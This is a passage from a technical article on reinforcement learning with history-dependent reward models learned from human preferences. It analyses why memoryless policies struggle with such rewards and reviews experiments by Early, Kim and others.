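The transformer's summary of the window is smaller, but the current summary and the next input may not be enough to determine the next summary. For example, if a visit to the key zone counts for 100 steps, a summary that records only "visited within the window" doesn't show when the visit will drop out of the window. The agent needs to know this to plan its next trip to the key.

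In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues gave the policy only the current state. They trained it with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. In an additional experiment, they appended "historical information" to the state, but this was only the reward the model had predicted for the previous step. That single number cannot replace the window, since many different histories lead to the same reward.

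Later work has kept the window and the ordinary policy. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes states and actions with separate transformers before relating them to each other. During policy training, it slides a window over the past and uses the last reward in the model's output as the reward for the current step.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) transfers preferences learned on some robot tasks to new tasks. It scores the last $H$ steps as a whole and uses that score as the reward for the current step. The model averages features over the window, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the score. The memory still has to record the order, because the order determines which step drops out of the window next. An action in the middle of an episode affects $H$ successive rewards, while the last action affects only one. If the policy sees only the current state, its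 rewards depend largely on actions it can no longer see.

*Diffusion Preference-based Reward*, or *DPR* (2025), avoids the issue by scoring each state–action pair separately, so it ignores history. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) gives the policy a learned memory, the estimated state of a finite-state machine, but the model learns from rewards observed in the environment rather than from human labels.

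| Reward model | Memory that makes the reward Markovian | What the policy observes |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Early and colleagues | Output and cell vectors | Current state and two-dimensional hidden state |
| Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues | Previous 99 steps | Current state; in one experiment also the previous reward |
| Transformer of Zhao and colleagues | Rest of the window | Current state |
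| Window score of Wang and colleagues | Rest of the window | Current state |
| *DPR* | None | Current state |
| *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* | Machine state | Current state and estimated machine state |

### The policy maximises a different sum

Giving the policy the full window would make the Preference Transformer's reward Markovian, but the policy would still not maximise the quantity that Kim and colleagues fitted to people's choices. Their model produces a reward $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$ for each step and scores a clip by the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, where the weights add up to 1. Each reward depends only on the steps up to $t$, but each weight depends on the whole clip, including later steps.

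Kim and colleagues train the policy with $\hat r_t$ as the reward and drop the weights, leaving their use in reinforcement learning to future work. The weight at step $t$ depends on the full clip, so it can't be computed until the later steps have happened.

Dropping the weights can reverse a preference. Consider two invented clips of four steps:

| Clip | Step rewards | Weights | Weighted sum | Plain sum |
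|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 7 | 10 |

The reward model predicts an 88% probability that a person will prefer B, because B's striking final moment dominates the judgement. A policy that maximises the plain sum chooses A. The two criteria agree on clips of equal length if all the weights are equal, but then the weights serve no purpose. How often the rankings differ in practice depends on how unevenly the model spreads its weights. Kim and colleagues found that the weights spike at critical events, such as a four-legged robot turning towards its goal or flipping over.

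Zhao and colleagues fit a plain sum of step rewards to the preferences, so they have no separate weights to drop. They argue that attention inside the network already weights each reward. Their method and the Preference Transformer still share a subtler mismatch between how the reward model is trained and how it is used. When the model learns from a 100-step clip, it computes the reward for the tenth step from ten steps of context and the reward for the hundredth step from a hundred. From the hundredth step of an episode onward, the policy receives every reward from the last position of a full window. Training does not ensure that these last-position rewards add up to the score the model would give the same stretch of behaviour as a single clip.

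Discounting also changes the sum, even for a reward model with no weights or windows. Early and colleagues fitted their reward models to undiscounted totals and then trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$. Measured from the start of a 100-step episode, the last reward counts for 0.37 of its undiscounted value, and in Lunar Lander, with 500 steps, it counts for less than 0.01.

### Scale and size of the memory

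Neural networks usually learn faster when their inputs have similar ranges. The entries of an LSTM's output vector always lie between −1 and 1, but each step can add up to 1 to an entry of the cell, so after 500 steps a value could in principle approach 500. The wrapper can divide the cell by its typical size in the training data or pass on $\tanh(c)$, although $\tanh$ makes large values almost indistinguishable. The scaling should stay constant while the policy learns, because otherwise the policy would receive different numbers for the same memory at different times.

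The reward model's inputs need to be scaled as they were in training. Early and colleagues standardised the positions in the Key task by their mean and spread. In Lunar Lander, a few extreme rotation values distorted that method, so they mapped each variable to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. They also divided the returns by 100, so a trajectory with a return of 700 had a label of 7. For the Key task and the three similar ones, they trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. A wrapper has to disable dropout, because otherwise the same history can produce different memories and rewards.

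Early and colleagues limited the LSTMs to two units because they knew two numbers could hold everything their tasks required, and because two-dimensional memories are easy to plot. With human labels, nobody knows the right size in advance. A reward model with too little memory cannot represent the evaluator's rule, and one with too much gives the policy more inputs to learn from, many of them irrelevant.

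The design of the reward model also affects what its memory stores. In the simpler LSTM models, the part of the network that outputs the reward receives only the memory, so the memory must describe the latest state and action as well as the past. The model that performed best on average adds a skip connection, which sends features of the latest state and action directly to that part. The memory can then mainly store history, which the policy cannot get from the environment state.

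### Short segments and long episodes

Early and colleagues trained their reward models on whole episodes, which were as long as the episodes the agents later learned in. People who compare clips usually see much less of an episode. Kim and colleagues showed them clips of 100 steps, or three seconds, while a Hopper episode can last 1,000 steps.

An LSTM trained on such clips starts each one from $h_0$, even if the clip comes from the middle of an episode, and never runs for more than 100 steps during training. The wrapper then runs it for 1,000 steps. Suppose one cell entry counts time by adding 0.02 per step. It reaches 2 at the end of a clip, where its $\tanh$ is 0.96, and 20 at the end of the episode, where its $\tanh$ is practically 1. The output that tracked time during training therefore barely changes for most of the episode.

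The wrapper could reset the memory every 100 steps to stay within the sequence lengths seen in training. An agent that picked up the key at step 95 would then lose credit for it at step 100, and the policy would need to know how many steps remain before the next reset. Alternatively, at every step, the wrapper could rerun the LSTM from $h_0$ over the last 100 steps. That turns the LSTM into a windowed model, so the policy needs the whole window again.

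If a windowed model has learned the key rule, the key stops counting once the visit to the key zone drops out of the window. In an episode of 500 steps, the best policy for this learned reward would repeatedly leave the treasure to revisit the key zone, although the true rule requires only one visit.

Comparisons of equally long clips also can't determine whether a constant should be added to the reward at every step. Adding 1 to every step reward raises both clips' scores by the same amount, so the predicted choice stays the same. But it can change the best policy if the agent can affect when an episode ends. In Lunar Lander, the episode ends when the craft flies off the screen, so a low enough constant would make leaving early the best option. Labels that give an episode's total reward do determine the constant, because adding 1 to every step would change the predicted total.

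Longer clips would let the reward model learn longer dependencies, but each label would contain less information about any single step. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, which studies rewards that arrive once for a whole stretch of steps, found that dividing them among the steps becomes harder as the stretch gets longer. Its method lets each step's share depend on later steps as well as earlier ones, so a wrapper could compute that share only after the stretch had ended. No memory of the past would make this reward Markovian when the agent acts.

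## What goes wrong when the policy cannot see the memory

Several reward models in the previous section depend on the past, but the policies trained on them see only the current state. This causes four problems. The policy has to treat situations with the same current state alike, even when their pasts differ. The average reward for an action also shifts with the policy's own behaviour. One-step value updates spread the resulting errors to other states, and actions whose reward comes only later get no credit.

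### One rule for different situations

In the three-cell corridor, the best memoryless policy earns 0.5 and a policy that sees the memory earns 2. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that this kind of loss has no upper limit. Their example has two hidden states that look identical, and it amounts to a reward with one bit of memory. The agent chooses between actions A and B at every step. It gains $R$ if it switches from its previous action and loses $R$ if it repeats it. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are:

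| Policy | Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the memory | Switches at every step | 10 |
| Memoryless and deterministic | Repeats one action forever | −8 at best |
| Memoryless and random | Picks A or B with equal probability | 0 on average |
| Follows a clock | Alternates A and B | 8 at worst |

Every gap in the table grows in proportion to $R$. Randomizing recovers part of the loss, because half of the random choices are switches. Kaelbling (1996) describes an even worse case for deterministic policies, in which an agent is trying to reach a printer. Any deterministic policy without memory takes infinitely many steps on average to get there.

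Aliasing also makes it unclear which memoryless policy is best. In an ordinary MDP, some policy is optimal from every state, so an algorithm can improve the choice in each state separately. Singh and colleagues construct problems where no memoryless policy is best from every state. In the corridor, going right more often at M helps an agent with the key and hurts one without it. One therefore has to compare memoryless policies by a single number, such as the average return from the start of an episode.

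Finding the policy that maximises this number can take an impractical amount of computation. Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, cites a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best memoryless policy in a partially observable problem is NP-hard, even with complete knowledge of the problem. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-hard problems.

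Littman's result concerns partial observability in general, but finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even when only the reward's memory is hidden. Suppose the agent starts each episode by seeing a random requirement, such as "answer yes to question 2 or no to question 5". It then answers all the questions one at a time, in a fixed order, and earns 1 at the end if it has met the requirement. The memory has to hold only the requirement and whether the agent has met it yet. A policy that sees this memory can always earn 1. A memoryless policy sees only the current question, so it must use the same answers for every requirement. Finding the answers that meet the most requirements is the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

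### A reward that shifts with the policy

A memoryless learner in the corridor sometimes earns 1 for going right from M and sometimes 0. The reward depends on whether the learner has the key, but to the learner the variation looks like random noise. The average reward depends on how often the learner has the key when it goes right, which depends on its own policy.

Suppose again that the policy goes left at M with probability $p$, and always goes right at L and R. The average reward for going right from M follows in three steps:

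1. Every episode starts with one visit to M without the key.
2. With probability $p$, the agent goes left and returns to M with the key. An episode therefore contains $p$ visits with the key on average. The four moves leave no time for the agent to act at M a third time.
3. The policy can't distinguish the two visits, so it goes right with probability $1-p$ on each. Per episode, it goes right $1-p$ times without the key, earning 0, and $p(1-p)$ times with the key, earning 1.

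Dividing the total reward by the number of moves to the right gives

$$\bar r(M, \text{right}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p) + p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

This is 0.47 at $p = 0.9$, 1/3 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.1$. It is close to 0 when $p$ is small, because the agent then almost never has the key. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, derive the general rule. For a reward memory and a memoryless policy $\mu$, it becomes

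$$\bar r_\mu(s, a) = \sum_h \Pr\nolimits_\mu(h \mid s)\; R\big(s, a, \delta(h, s, a)\big),$$

where $\Pr_\mu(h \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ on which the memory is $h$.

The average can fall because the learner acts on it. At $p = 0.5$, going right earns 1/3 at once and going left earns nothing. If the learner responds by going right more often, until $p = 0.1$, the reward for going right drops to 0.09, even though the environment and the reward model haven't changed.

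The learner's estimate also lags behind this change, especially if the learner trains from a replay buffer. Suppose half of the stored episodes come from the policy with $p = 0.5$ and half from the one with $p = 0.1$. Going right from M then earns 0.20 on average across the buffer, which differs from the average under either policy. It also differs from the actual reward for going right on either visit to M, which is 0 without the key and 1 with it.

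### Errors that spread and policies that never settle

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. In an ordinary MDP it finds the optimal values whatever policy collects the data, as long as that policy keeps trying every action in every state. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) analyses Q-learning when the learner's state leaves out relevant history. The paper splits each update into the usual correction, random noise and an offset caused by the missing history. If the policy that collects the data stays fixed, the offset averages to zero in the long run, so Q-learning still converges.

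It converges to the solution of an averaged problem, though. Under the spectator condition, the averaging affects only the reward:

$$Q_\mu(s,a) = \bar r_\mu(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} Q_\mu(s', a').$$

The limit depends on $\mu$, the policy that collected the data, through $\bar r_\mu$, so two learners that explore the same environment differently can arrive at different values and policies, even with unlimited data. Bootstrapping carries the error in $\bar r_\mu(s,a)$ to every state from which the agent can reach $s$.

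Chandak and colleagues also bound the error for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference that the missing history can make to the probability of any event at the next observation. The learned values are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the values that account for the full history. The bound applies to a hidden reward memory only if the reward is counted as part of the observation.

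With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $100\varepsilon$, and since all values lie between 0 and 10, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1. In the corridor with $p = 0.5$, going right from M gives a reward of 1 a third of the time overall but every time when the agent has the key, a difference of 2/3. The bound is therefore of little use when the reward depends this much on the memory.

*On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) gives an exact condition for Q-learning to find the optimal values. All histories that look the same to the learner must have the same optimal value for each action, though they can differ in other ways. In one of the paper's examples, with $\gamma = 0.9$, two situations that look alike give immediate rewards of 0.24 and 0, but both have a value of 4.74 because the second leads to higher rewards later.

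Under the spectator condition, the futures can't compensate in this way. Suppose that $Q^*(s,h,a)$ equals some $q(s,a)$ whatever the memory $h$ is. The value of the next situation then depends only on $s'$, so we can write it as $v(s')$. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$R(s, a, h^+) = q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $h$, so the reward can't depend on $h$. When the reward does depend on memory that the visible state doesn't reveal, Q-learning on $s$ alone gets some Q-values wrong. It may still choose the right actions if the same action is best for every value of the memory.

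These convergence results assume a fixed exploration policy, but in practice the agent usually follows its latest estimates, and changing the policy changes $\bar r_\mu$. Perkins gives an example where this never settles. The agent starts at A and chooses between two routes to C. The long route passes through B, and the agent then earns 1 for the final move from C. The short route goes straight to C, and the final move costs 1. C looks the same either way, so the reward there depends on a hidden memory of the route. The agent takes the route that it currently values more 90% of the time and the other route 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning approaches these values:

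| Route the agent mostly takes | Average reward at C | Learned value of long route | Learned value of short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Short | −0.8 | −0.65 | −0.72 |

When the agent mostly takes the long route, C looks good, and the short route seems better because it reaches C sooner. Once the agent switches to the short route, C looks bad, and the long route seems better because it delays the loss, so the agent keeps switching. The true returns are 0.81 for the long route and −0.9 for the short one, so the agent could quickly find the better route by averaging complete returns.

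Complete returns don't prevent every cycle. In Perkins's second example, the agent makes two choices in situations that look identical, and it gets more reward if the choices differ. While it mostly chooses action 0, most of its experience with action 1 comes from pairs in which the choices differ, so action 1 looks better. After it switches, the reverse happens. Perkins proves that Sarsa($\lambda$), a relative of Q-learning whose targets blend one-step estimates with longer returns, keeps alternating between the two deterministic policies for every setting of the blend, as long as the agent explores only a little. The best memoryless policy here chooses between the actions at random, but a learner that always favours the action with the higher estimate can't settle on a random mix.

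A bonus for randomness, like the one in Soft Actor-Critic, produces a mixed policy. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) prove in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* that Q-learning with such a bonus converges under a fixed exploration policy, and that the resulting policy is typically mixed. Its action probabilities depend on the size of the bonus and on how the agent explored, so they need not be the best ones.

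### Early actions lose their credit

Fetching the key earns no immediate reward. A learner that sees only the agent's current cell assigns M the same value whether or not the agent has the key, so its value estimate doesn't rise when the agent returns to M with the key.

In the corridor, we can calculate what Q-learning makes of this. Without discounting, and with episodes ending after the fourth move, it converges to

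$$Q(M, \text{right}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad Q(M, \text{left}) = \frac{2p}{(1+p)^2}.$$

The value of going right is the average reward of $p/(1+p)$ plus the learned value of R, which is also $p/(1+p)$. Going left leads to L, where a fraction $p/(1+p)$ of the agent's moves end the episode and the rest return it to M, so going left gets only $1/(1+p)$ of M's value. Q-learning therefore assigns right the higher value for every $p$ between 0 and 1, even though the agent can get any reward only by going left on its first move to fetch the key.

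The table compares these values with two alternatives. One is the output of a critic, a network that estimates values for the current policy, trained here with one-step targets. The other is the average of all the rewards that followed each choice at M.

| Estimate | Left, $p = 0.5$ | Right, $p = 0.5$ | Left, $p = 0.1$ | Right, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
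| One-step critic | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Average full return | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.18 |

Both one-step methods push the policy towards going right until the agent reaches L only through exploration. Full returns favour left when $p$ is below 0.5 and right when $p$ is above 0.5, so they push the policy towards $p = 0.5$, the best memoryless choice.

Pendrith and McGarity (1997), in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, give an example where Q-learning abandons the best policy even if it starts there. The agent makes two choices, one after the other, and receives a reward that depends on both:

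| | Second action 0 | Second action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First action 0 | 1 | −2 |
| First action 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both first actions lead to the same visible state with no immediate reward, so Q-learning gives them equal values and the agent comes to choose them about equally often. On average, the second action then earns 0.5 if it is 0 and 0 if it is 1. The agent therefore settles on 0 for its second action and earns 1 or 0, never the available 2. $n$-step targets fail in the same way if $n-1$ intermediate states are added between the two choices.

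Policy-gradient methods can avoid this loss of credit. They adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, using the rewards that followed each action. One episode gives the estimate

$$\hat g = \sum_t \Big( \sum_{k \ge t} r_k \Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Kar and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is unbiased even if rewards depend on the whole history. On average, it points in the direction that increases expected return fastest within the chosen class of policies. Their theorem covers policies with a learned memory, including the special case of a memoryless policy, where the memory holds only the latest observation.

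In the corridor, only episodes in which the agent goes left and then right at M earn anything. They occur with probability $p(1-p)$, and a total reward of 2 follows both choices. If we use $p$ itself as the parameter, the average estimate is

$$p(1-p) \cdot 2\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p}\right) = 2(1-p) - 2p = 2 - 4p,$$

which is the derivative of the expected return $2p(1-p)$. The term with $1/p$ is the credit for fetching the key, and the other is the credit for going right afterwards. Both act on the same probability, so they cancel at $p = 0.5$. The policy gets credit for fetching the key but can't use it to act differently on the two visits.

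A critic that sees only $s$ can still be useful. Subtracting its estimate $V(s_t)$ from the full return doesn't bias the gradient, because $V(s_t)$ doesn't depend on the action. Bias appears when the critic's estimate replaces rewards the agent received, as in the one-step target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$.

Many algorithms use a parameter $\lambda$ to blend one-step targets ($\lambda = 0$) with full returns ($\lambda = 1$). Pendrith and McGarity show that any $\lambda$ below 1 can lead to the wrong choice. In their example, an agent can stop now for a reward or continue through a state where it will earn 1. Episodes that start elsewhere also pass through that state but earn nothing, so its learned value $v$ is below 0.5. Without discounting, the estimate for continuing is $\lambda + (1-\lambda)v$. At $\lambda = 0.9$ this is less than 0.95, so the agent would stop for a reward of 0.97 and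 forgo the 1. The loss in this example is small when $\lambda$ is close to 1.

Discounting can bias even full returns. In another example from Pendrith and McGarity, an agent reaches the same decision point equally often by a short path and by one that takes an extra step. To meet their conditions, suppose action 0 earns 1.05 after the long path and 1 after the short one, while action 1 earns 0 after the long path and 2 after the short one. At the decision point, action 0 looks better, with an average of 1.025 against 1. Measured from the start of the episode with $\gamma = 0.9$, action 1 is better, at 0.90 against 0.88, because discounting reduces the reward after the long path more. Perkins avoids this bias by discounting every reward from the start of the episode. Policy-gradient code often omits the corresponding factor $\gamma^t$, which can introduce the same bias.

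### What more data and better algorithms can fix

More data reduces random error in the estimates, but it can't raise the limit that aliasing puts on a memoryless policy or remove the bias that hidden memory causes. With $p$ fixed at 0.5 in the corridor, more episodes bring the learner's average reward for going right closer to 1/3, which is the wrong value on both visits.

*Adaptive Agent Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) separates two sources of loss for Q-learning with a randomness bonus. The bonus itself causes a loss of at most $\tau \log |\mathcal{A}| / (1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is its size and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.69, and lowering $\tau$ reduces it. The other source is information missing from the agent's state. Further training on the same state can't recover that information, so the paper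 treats the choice of what the agent remembers as a separate optimization problem.

Giving the policy a clock can raise the best return it can reach, even though it still cannot see the memory. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan's 2024 work trains a separate set of values for each phase of a repeating cycle. In the endless row of cells described earlier, a cycle of three steps raises the best deterministic policy's return from 4.02 to 7.48, and one of nine steps raises it to 9.61. A longer cycle isn't always better, since a cycle of four steps gives only 6.18. The learner also has to estimate more values, and these still depend on how it explores.

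Full returns, or targets close to them, help with lost credit and with the errors that bootstrapping spreads. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Q-learning often performs poorly in partially observable problems, whereas Sarsa($\lambda$) often does very well. But even an unbiased gradient can lead to a poor policy. In Pendrith and McGarity's two-choice example, suppose the policy starts by choosing action 1 with probability 0.1 at both points. Following the gradient lowers both probabilities, and the policy eventually earns 1 instead of 2. From there, changing either choice alone makes the result worse.

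Full returns also make learning noisier. In the corridor with $p = 0.1$, only 9% of episodes contribute to the gradient estimate, and each of these contributes 17.8, while the average over all episodes is 1.6. Kar and colleagues prove that their method approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best policy. The leading term in their bound on the average squared gradient grows as $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ episodes of length $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If episodes become twice as long, keeping this term constant takes 128 times as many episodes, although actual learning may be much faster than the bound guarantees. A critic that sees $h$ can reduce the noise without this bias, even if the policy doesn't see $h$, but aliasing still limits how well the policy can do.

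## Experiments that give or withhold the hidden state

The most direct way to measure what a policy gains from the reward's memory is to train two agents on the same reward and give only one access to the memory. Researchers have made this comparison with hand-written rewards, exploration bonuses and rewards written by a language model, and the agents with access to the memory generally did better. There is much less evidence for rewards learned from human labels. Kim and colleagues gave policies one extra number about the past, and the policies' average scores fell, but that number carries much less information than the reward model's full memory.

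### Five tasks with a known answer

Early and colleagues ran the founding test in 2022. In each of their five tasks, the environment state leaves out something that the reward depends on:

| Task | What earns reward | True hidden state | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Each step in the treasure zone costs 1 for the first 50 steps and pays 1 afterwards | Step number | 0 to 100 |
| Moving | Each step in the treasure zone pays 1, but the zone slides left and right | Position and velocity of the zone | 0 to 0.8, and ±0.02 |
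| Key | Each step in the treasure zone pays 1 once the agent has the key | Whether the agent has the key | 0 or 1 |
| Charger | Each step in the treasure zone pays the agent's charge, which rises by 0.02 per step in a charging zone | Charge | 0 to 1 |
| Lunar Lander | Resting on the landing pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | Steps spent on the pad | 0 to 50 |

The first four experiments take place in the same square, and simple arithmetic shows how much an agent could gain from the missing information. In Timer, an agent that sat in the treasure zone for all 100 steps would lose 50 and then gain 50, for a total of zero, while one that entered at the right moment would earn 50. In Moving, the zone travels at a fifth of the agent's speed, so an agent that knows where the zone is can stay inside it. An agent that stands still in the middle of the zone's track is inside only about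 a quarter of the time.

In Charger, each step spent charging leaves one fewer step to collect the reward. If travel takes 5 of the 100 steps, an agent that charges for $n$ steps (up to 50) earns $0.02n(95-n)$, which peaks at about 45 when $n$ is 47 or 48. A policy that doesn't receive the charge level as input lacks the information to decide when to leave. In Lunar Lander, the craft should stay put on its tenth step on the pad and take off on its fiftieth, but it looks the same on both steps.

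Early and colleagues trained DQN agents for 400 episodes on the four tasks in the square, and SAC agents for 800 episodes on Lunar Lander. Some agents received the true reward and the true hidden state. Others received the true reward but saw only the environment state. The rest received their reward and hidden state from a trained LSTM with a two-number memory, through the wrapper described earlier. Each agent's final score was the true reward, regardless of which reward it had trained on.

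The agents that had the true reward but not the hidden state performed poorly, which agrees with the theory. This comparison is controlled because the baseline agents differed only in what they saw. Among the agents with learned rewards, those that used the LSTM with a skip connection did best and came closest to the agents with the true reward and hidden state.

The experiments compared the skip-connection model with two others. The simplest LSTM predicts only the total return, and its step rewards are the differences between successive predictions. The other predicts a reward for each step, but from its memory alone. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three models learned to land and reliably earned the maximum of 49 points for resting on the pad. Only the agents trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to hover. They earned about 200 points from hovering at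 their peak, while the other agents almost never earned any. Hovering earns one point per step, and the maximum is less than 450 because the craft first has to land and spend 50 steps on the pad.

No run trained a policy on a learned reward without also giving it the learned memory. The results therefore show that a learned reward and a learned memory work well together, but not how much giving the policy the memory contributed. Only the two baselines measure that, and they used an exact reward and an exact memory.

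The conditions were also easier than they would be with human evaluators. The programmed labels gave total returns, which are more informative than the comparisons people usually give. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped labels between trajectories. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the skip-connection model predicted as badly as a memoryless model trained on perfect labels. They don't report how agents trained on the noisy models performed. They also trained each reward model only once, before the agent started learning, so the agents never had to adapt to changes in how the model's memory encoded the past.

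The Lunar Lander results also relied on knowledge of the true reward. Some of the ten reward models of each design got stuck at a poor fit, and the published prediction errors are averages over the best five. Early and colleagues picked these five by their errors in predicting the reward at each step, but nobody would know the true step rewards if the labels came from people. They also designed the models to discourage negative rewards because they knew the true reward was never negative.

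The training data came from agents that had learned from the true reward. Early and colleagues started with 12,000 of these agents' trajectories and kept 9,762, capping the number with each kind of outcome. They defend using trained agents as a way to test learning from purposeful behaviour, since random actions would almost never produce a landing followed by a hover. But a project without a reward function couldn't collect its first trajectories this way.

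### When the learned memory beat the true one

On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents with the skip-connection model scored higher than agents trained with the true reward and the true hidden state. The second group had everything needed for an optimal policy, so it must have scored lower because its task was harder to learn.

Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory is easier to use, and their plots of it support this by showing that the crucial distinction in each task is easy for a policy to detect. In Timer, the memory moves along a curve as time passes, and the points are sparser around step 50, when the treasure starts to give reward. In Lunar Lander, the memory clearly separates a craft that still has to wait on the pad from one that should take off.

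They also suggest that errors in the learned reward may have helped. The true Lunar Lander reward is the same throughout the hover zone, but their best reward model gave more reward in the upper half, where the craft is less likely to sink out of the zone by accident. It also gave small penalties near the edges of the screen, where flying out ends the episode. Finally, it gave intermediate rewards that could guide the craft from the pad up to the hover zone.

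Differences in scale could also explain the result. Only Timer and Lunar Lander have a raw counter as their true hidden state, and it reaches 100 in Timer and 50 in Lunar Lander. The other tasks' hidden states never exceed 1. In Timer, a move changes a coordinate by 0.1, while the counter rises by 1 at every step. A neural network typically starts with weights of similar size on all its inputs, so the counter would affect its early estimates much more than the agent's position would. The LSTM's output vector avoids this problem because its values stay between −1 and 1.

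This explanation is an inference from the task definitions. Early and colleagues rescaled the reward model's input, but the training settings they list for the agents include no rescaling of the agents' input. JAEarly's guide to the project's code, *MIL for Non Markovian Reward Modelling*, doesn't mention any either. The wrapper could still rescale the agents' input.

Ten training runs on Timer with the counter divided by 100 would test the effect of its scale. Each run takes 8 to 12 minutes, so the test would take two hours at most. If those agents caught up, scale would be the likely cause of the gap. Training agents on the true reward while giving them the learned memory would show whether the advantage comes from the memory or from the shape of the learned reward.

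### One extra number under a human-trained reward

Kim and colleagues used human labels, which they supplied themselves, for 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They trained their own transformer reward model on these labels, and a version of the skip-connection LSTM as a baseline. They then trained policies with IQL on recorded behaviour, first with only the current state as input and then with the previous step's predicted reward added.

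The tasks were AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal, and locomotion, in which a one-legged or two-legged robot moves forward. On the benchmark's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each entry below is the average over four datasets, with eight runs on each:

| Reward model | Tasks | Current state only | With previous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
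| Transformer | AntMaze | 49.35 | 37.79 |
| Transformer | Locomotion | 83.72 | 76.91 |
| LSTM | AntMaze | 24.29 | 19.96 |
| LSTM | Locomotion | 70.98 | 51.92 |

The two reward models and eight datasets give 16 comparisons. The extra input lowered the score in 12 of them, raised it in three and left one at zero. On the hopper-medium-expert dataset, scores rose with both reward models, from 68.96 to 79.84 with the transformer and from 38.63 to 55.80 with the LSTM. Chance could explain both rises, because scores on that dataset varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of around 30 points or more. Chance is less likely to explain some of the falls. In one of the large mazes, the transformer's score fell from 42.38 to 25.63, a drop of more than four times the standard error of the difference.

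The previous reward can't replace either model's full memory, so the reward was still non-Markovian for these policies. These results are therefore consistent with the theorem that the augmented state is sufficient.

The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a learning algorithm may not find. A policy can ignore an extra input, so adding one never lowers the best return available. The drop must have come from the learning process or from the way performance was scored. Kim and colleagues suspect the learning process, because they kept the original settings of IQL, which its developers tuned for policies that receive only the current state. Another possible cause is that the previous rewards depend on the recorded behaviour during training, but on the new policy's own behaviour once it starts to act. The policy may then receive values that were absent from the training data.

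The scores measure the benchmark's own reward, but the policies were trained on a reward learned from people's choices, so a policy could have got better at earning the learned reward and still scored lower. The benchmark rewards depend mainly on the present, such as how fast the robot is moving or whether it is near the goal, so even a perfect memory might have added little to these scores. Kim and colleagues had evaluators judge agents directly, but only to compare the reward models, not policies with and without the extra input.

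The experiment shows that extra inputs can reduce performance. The four averages fell by 8% to 27%, so it is worth retuning the algorithm after adding memory to a policy and keeping the version without memory as a baseline.

It also shows that a reward model with memory can help a policy that can't see the memory. Policies trained on the transformer's reward saw only the current state and averaged 83.72 on locomotion, almost the same as the 84.37 of policies trained on the benchmark's own reward. Policies trained on a memoryless model's reward averaged 62.43. The transformer also did better in AntMaze when a program produced the labels from a reward that didn't depend on history, averaging 50.00 against 26.31 for the memoryless model. Kim and colleagues think the history helps the transformer produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

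### Exploration bonuses with visible counts

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, showed agents the complete memory behind a different kind of reward. An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching places that the agent has rarely visited, and it helps when the task's own reward is too rare to learn from. One of their bonuses pays 1 for the first visit to a state and nothing for later visits. Another pays

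$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s')}},$$

where $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the new state $s'$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

The visit counts are this reward's memory. They meet the spectator condition because they don't affect how the agent moves, and each step adds 1 to a single count. Agents trained with such bonuses usually don't see the counts. The paper's method, SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), adds them to the agent's observation and leaves the bonus unchanged.

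The three-cell corridor shows why this helps. Suppose the agent starts at M and earns 1 for its first visit to each end. A policy that sees the counts can visit L, return to M and then go to R, earning 2 in total. A deterministic policy that sees only the cell always makes the same choice at M, so it visits only one end and earns 1.

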